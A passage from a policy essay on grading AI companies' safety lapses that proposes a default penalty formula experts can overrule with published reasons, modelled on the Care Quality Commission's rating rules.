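Companies can also game a formula more easily, because they know what to aim for. B could cut its penalty from 6.4 to 1.9 by persuading the grader that its three lapses were one long fault, a much larger reduction than it could get from a better repair. Experts with discretion can reject such a claim, but a company may still sway them with a polished report or a friendly briefing. If nobody publishes the experts' reasoning, readers won't know if this happened.

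### A default that experts can overrule

A grader can publish a formula as the default and let its experts depart from the result if they give reasons. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health and social care in England, does something similar.

CQC inspectors rate each service on five questions, such as whether it is safe and whether it is well led. According to CQC's *Assessing quality and performance*, a care home is normally rated "inadequate" overall if two or more of the five ratings are inadequate. It is normally rated "good" if none is inadequate and no more than one is "requires improvement". Inspectors can depart from these rules after considering the extent and impact of their concerns, the risk to people, their confidence in the provider, and whether the provider has already acted. They must record their reason in the report, and CQC then reviews the decision for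 consistency.

The care-home rules also show why some discretion is unavoidable. A home with one inadequate rating and four good ones doesn't meet the published conditions for any overall rating. A formula for AI lapses would have similar gaps, probably more of them, because the lapses vary so much.

This arrangement depends on the quality of the experts. The King's Fund (2025), a British health think tank, reviewed the evidence on regulating care and recommended that inspection teams be able to use their professional judgement. It also noted that recent reviews of CQC found that some inspectors lacked knowledge of the sectors they inspected, which damaged their credibility with providers. An AI grader's panel would need both people who understand models and someone who understands incident investigation.

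The panel might accept the default penalties for B and C but raise A's from 2.5 to 10, because A has shown no sign of a repair. The grader would publish both figures and the reason. If A had withdrawn the product, the panel could leave the penalty at 2.5 and explain why. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers can already attach brief justifications to their grades, so requiring one only for departures from the default penalty would add little work.

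Two precautions would make the arrangement harder to abuse. Reviewers should score severity before they see the ranking, or they may adjust the scores until the order looks right. The grader should also count how often the panel departs from the formula. If the panel makes the same departure in several cases, such as refusing a time discount for unrepaired lapses, the grader should add it to the formula and apply it to every company from the next edition.
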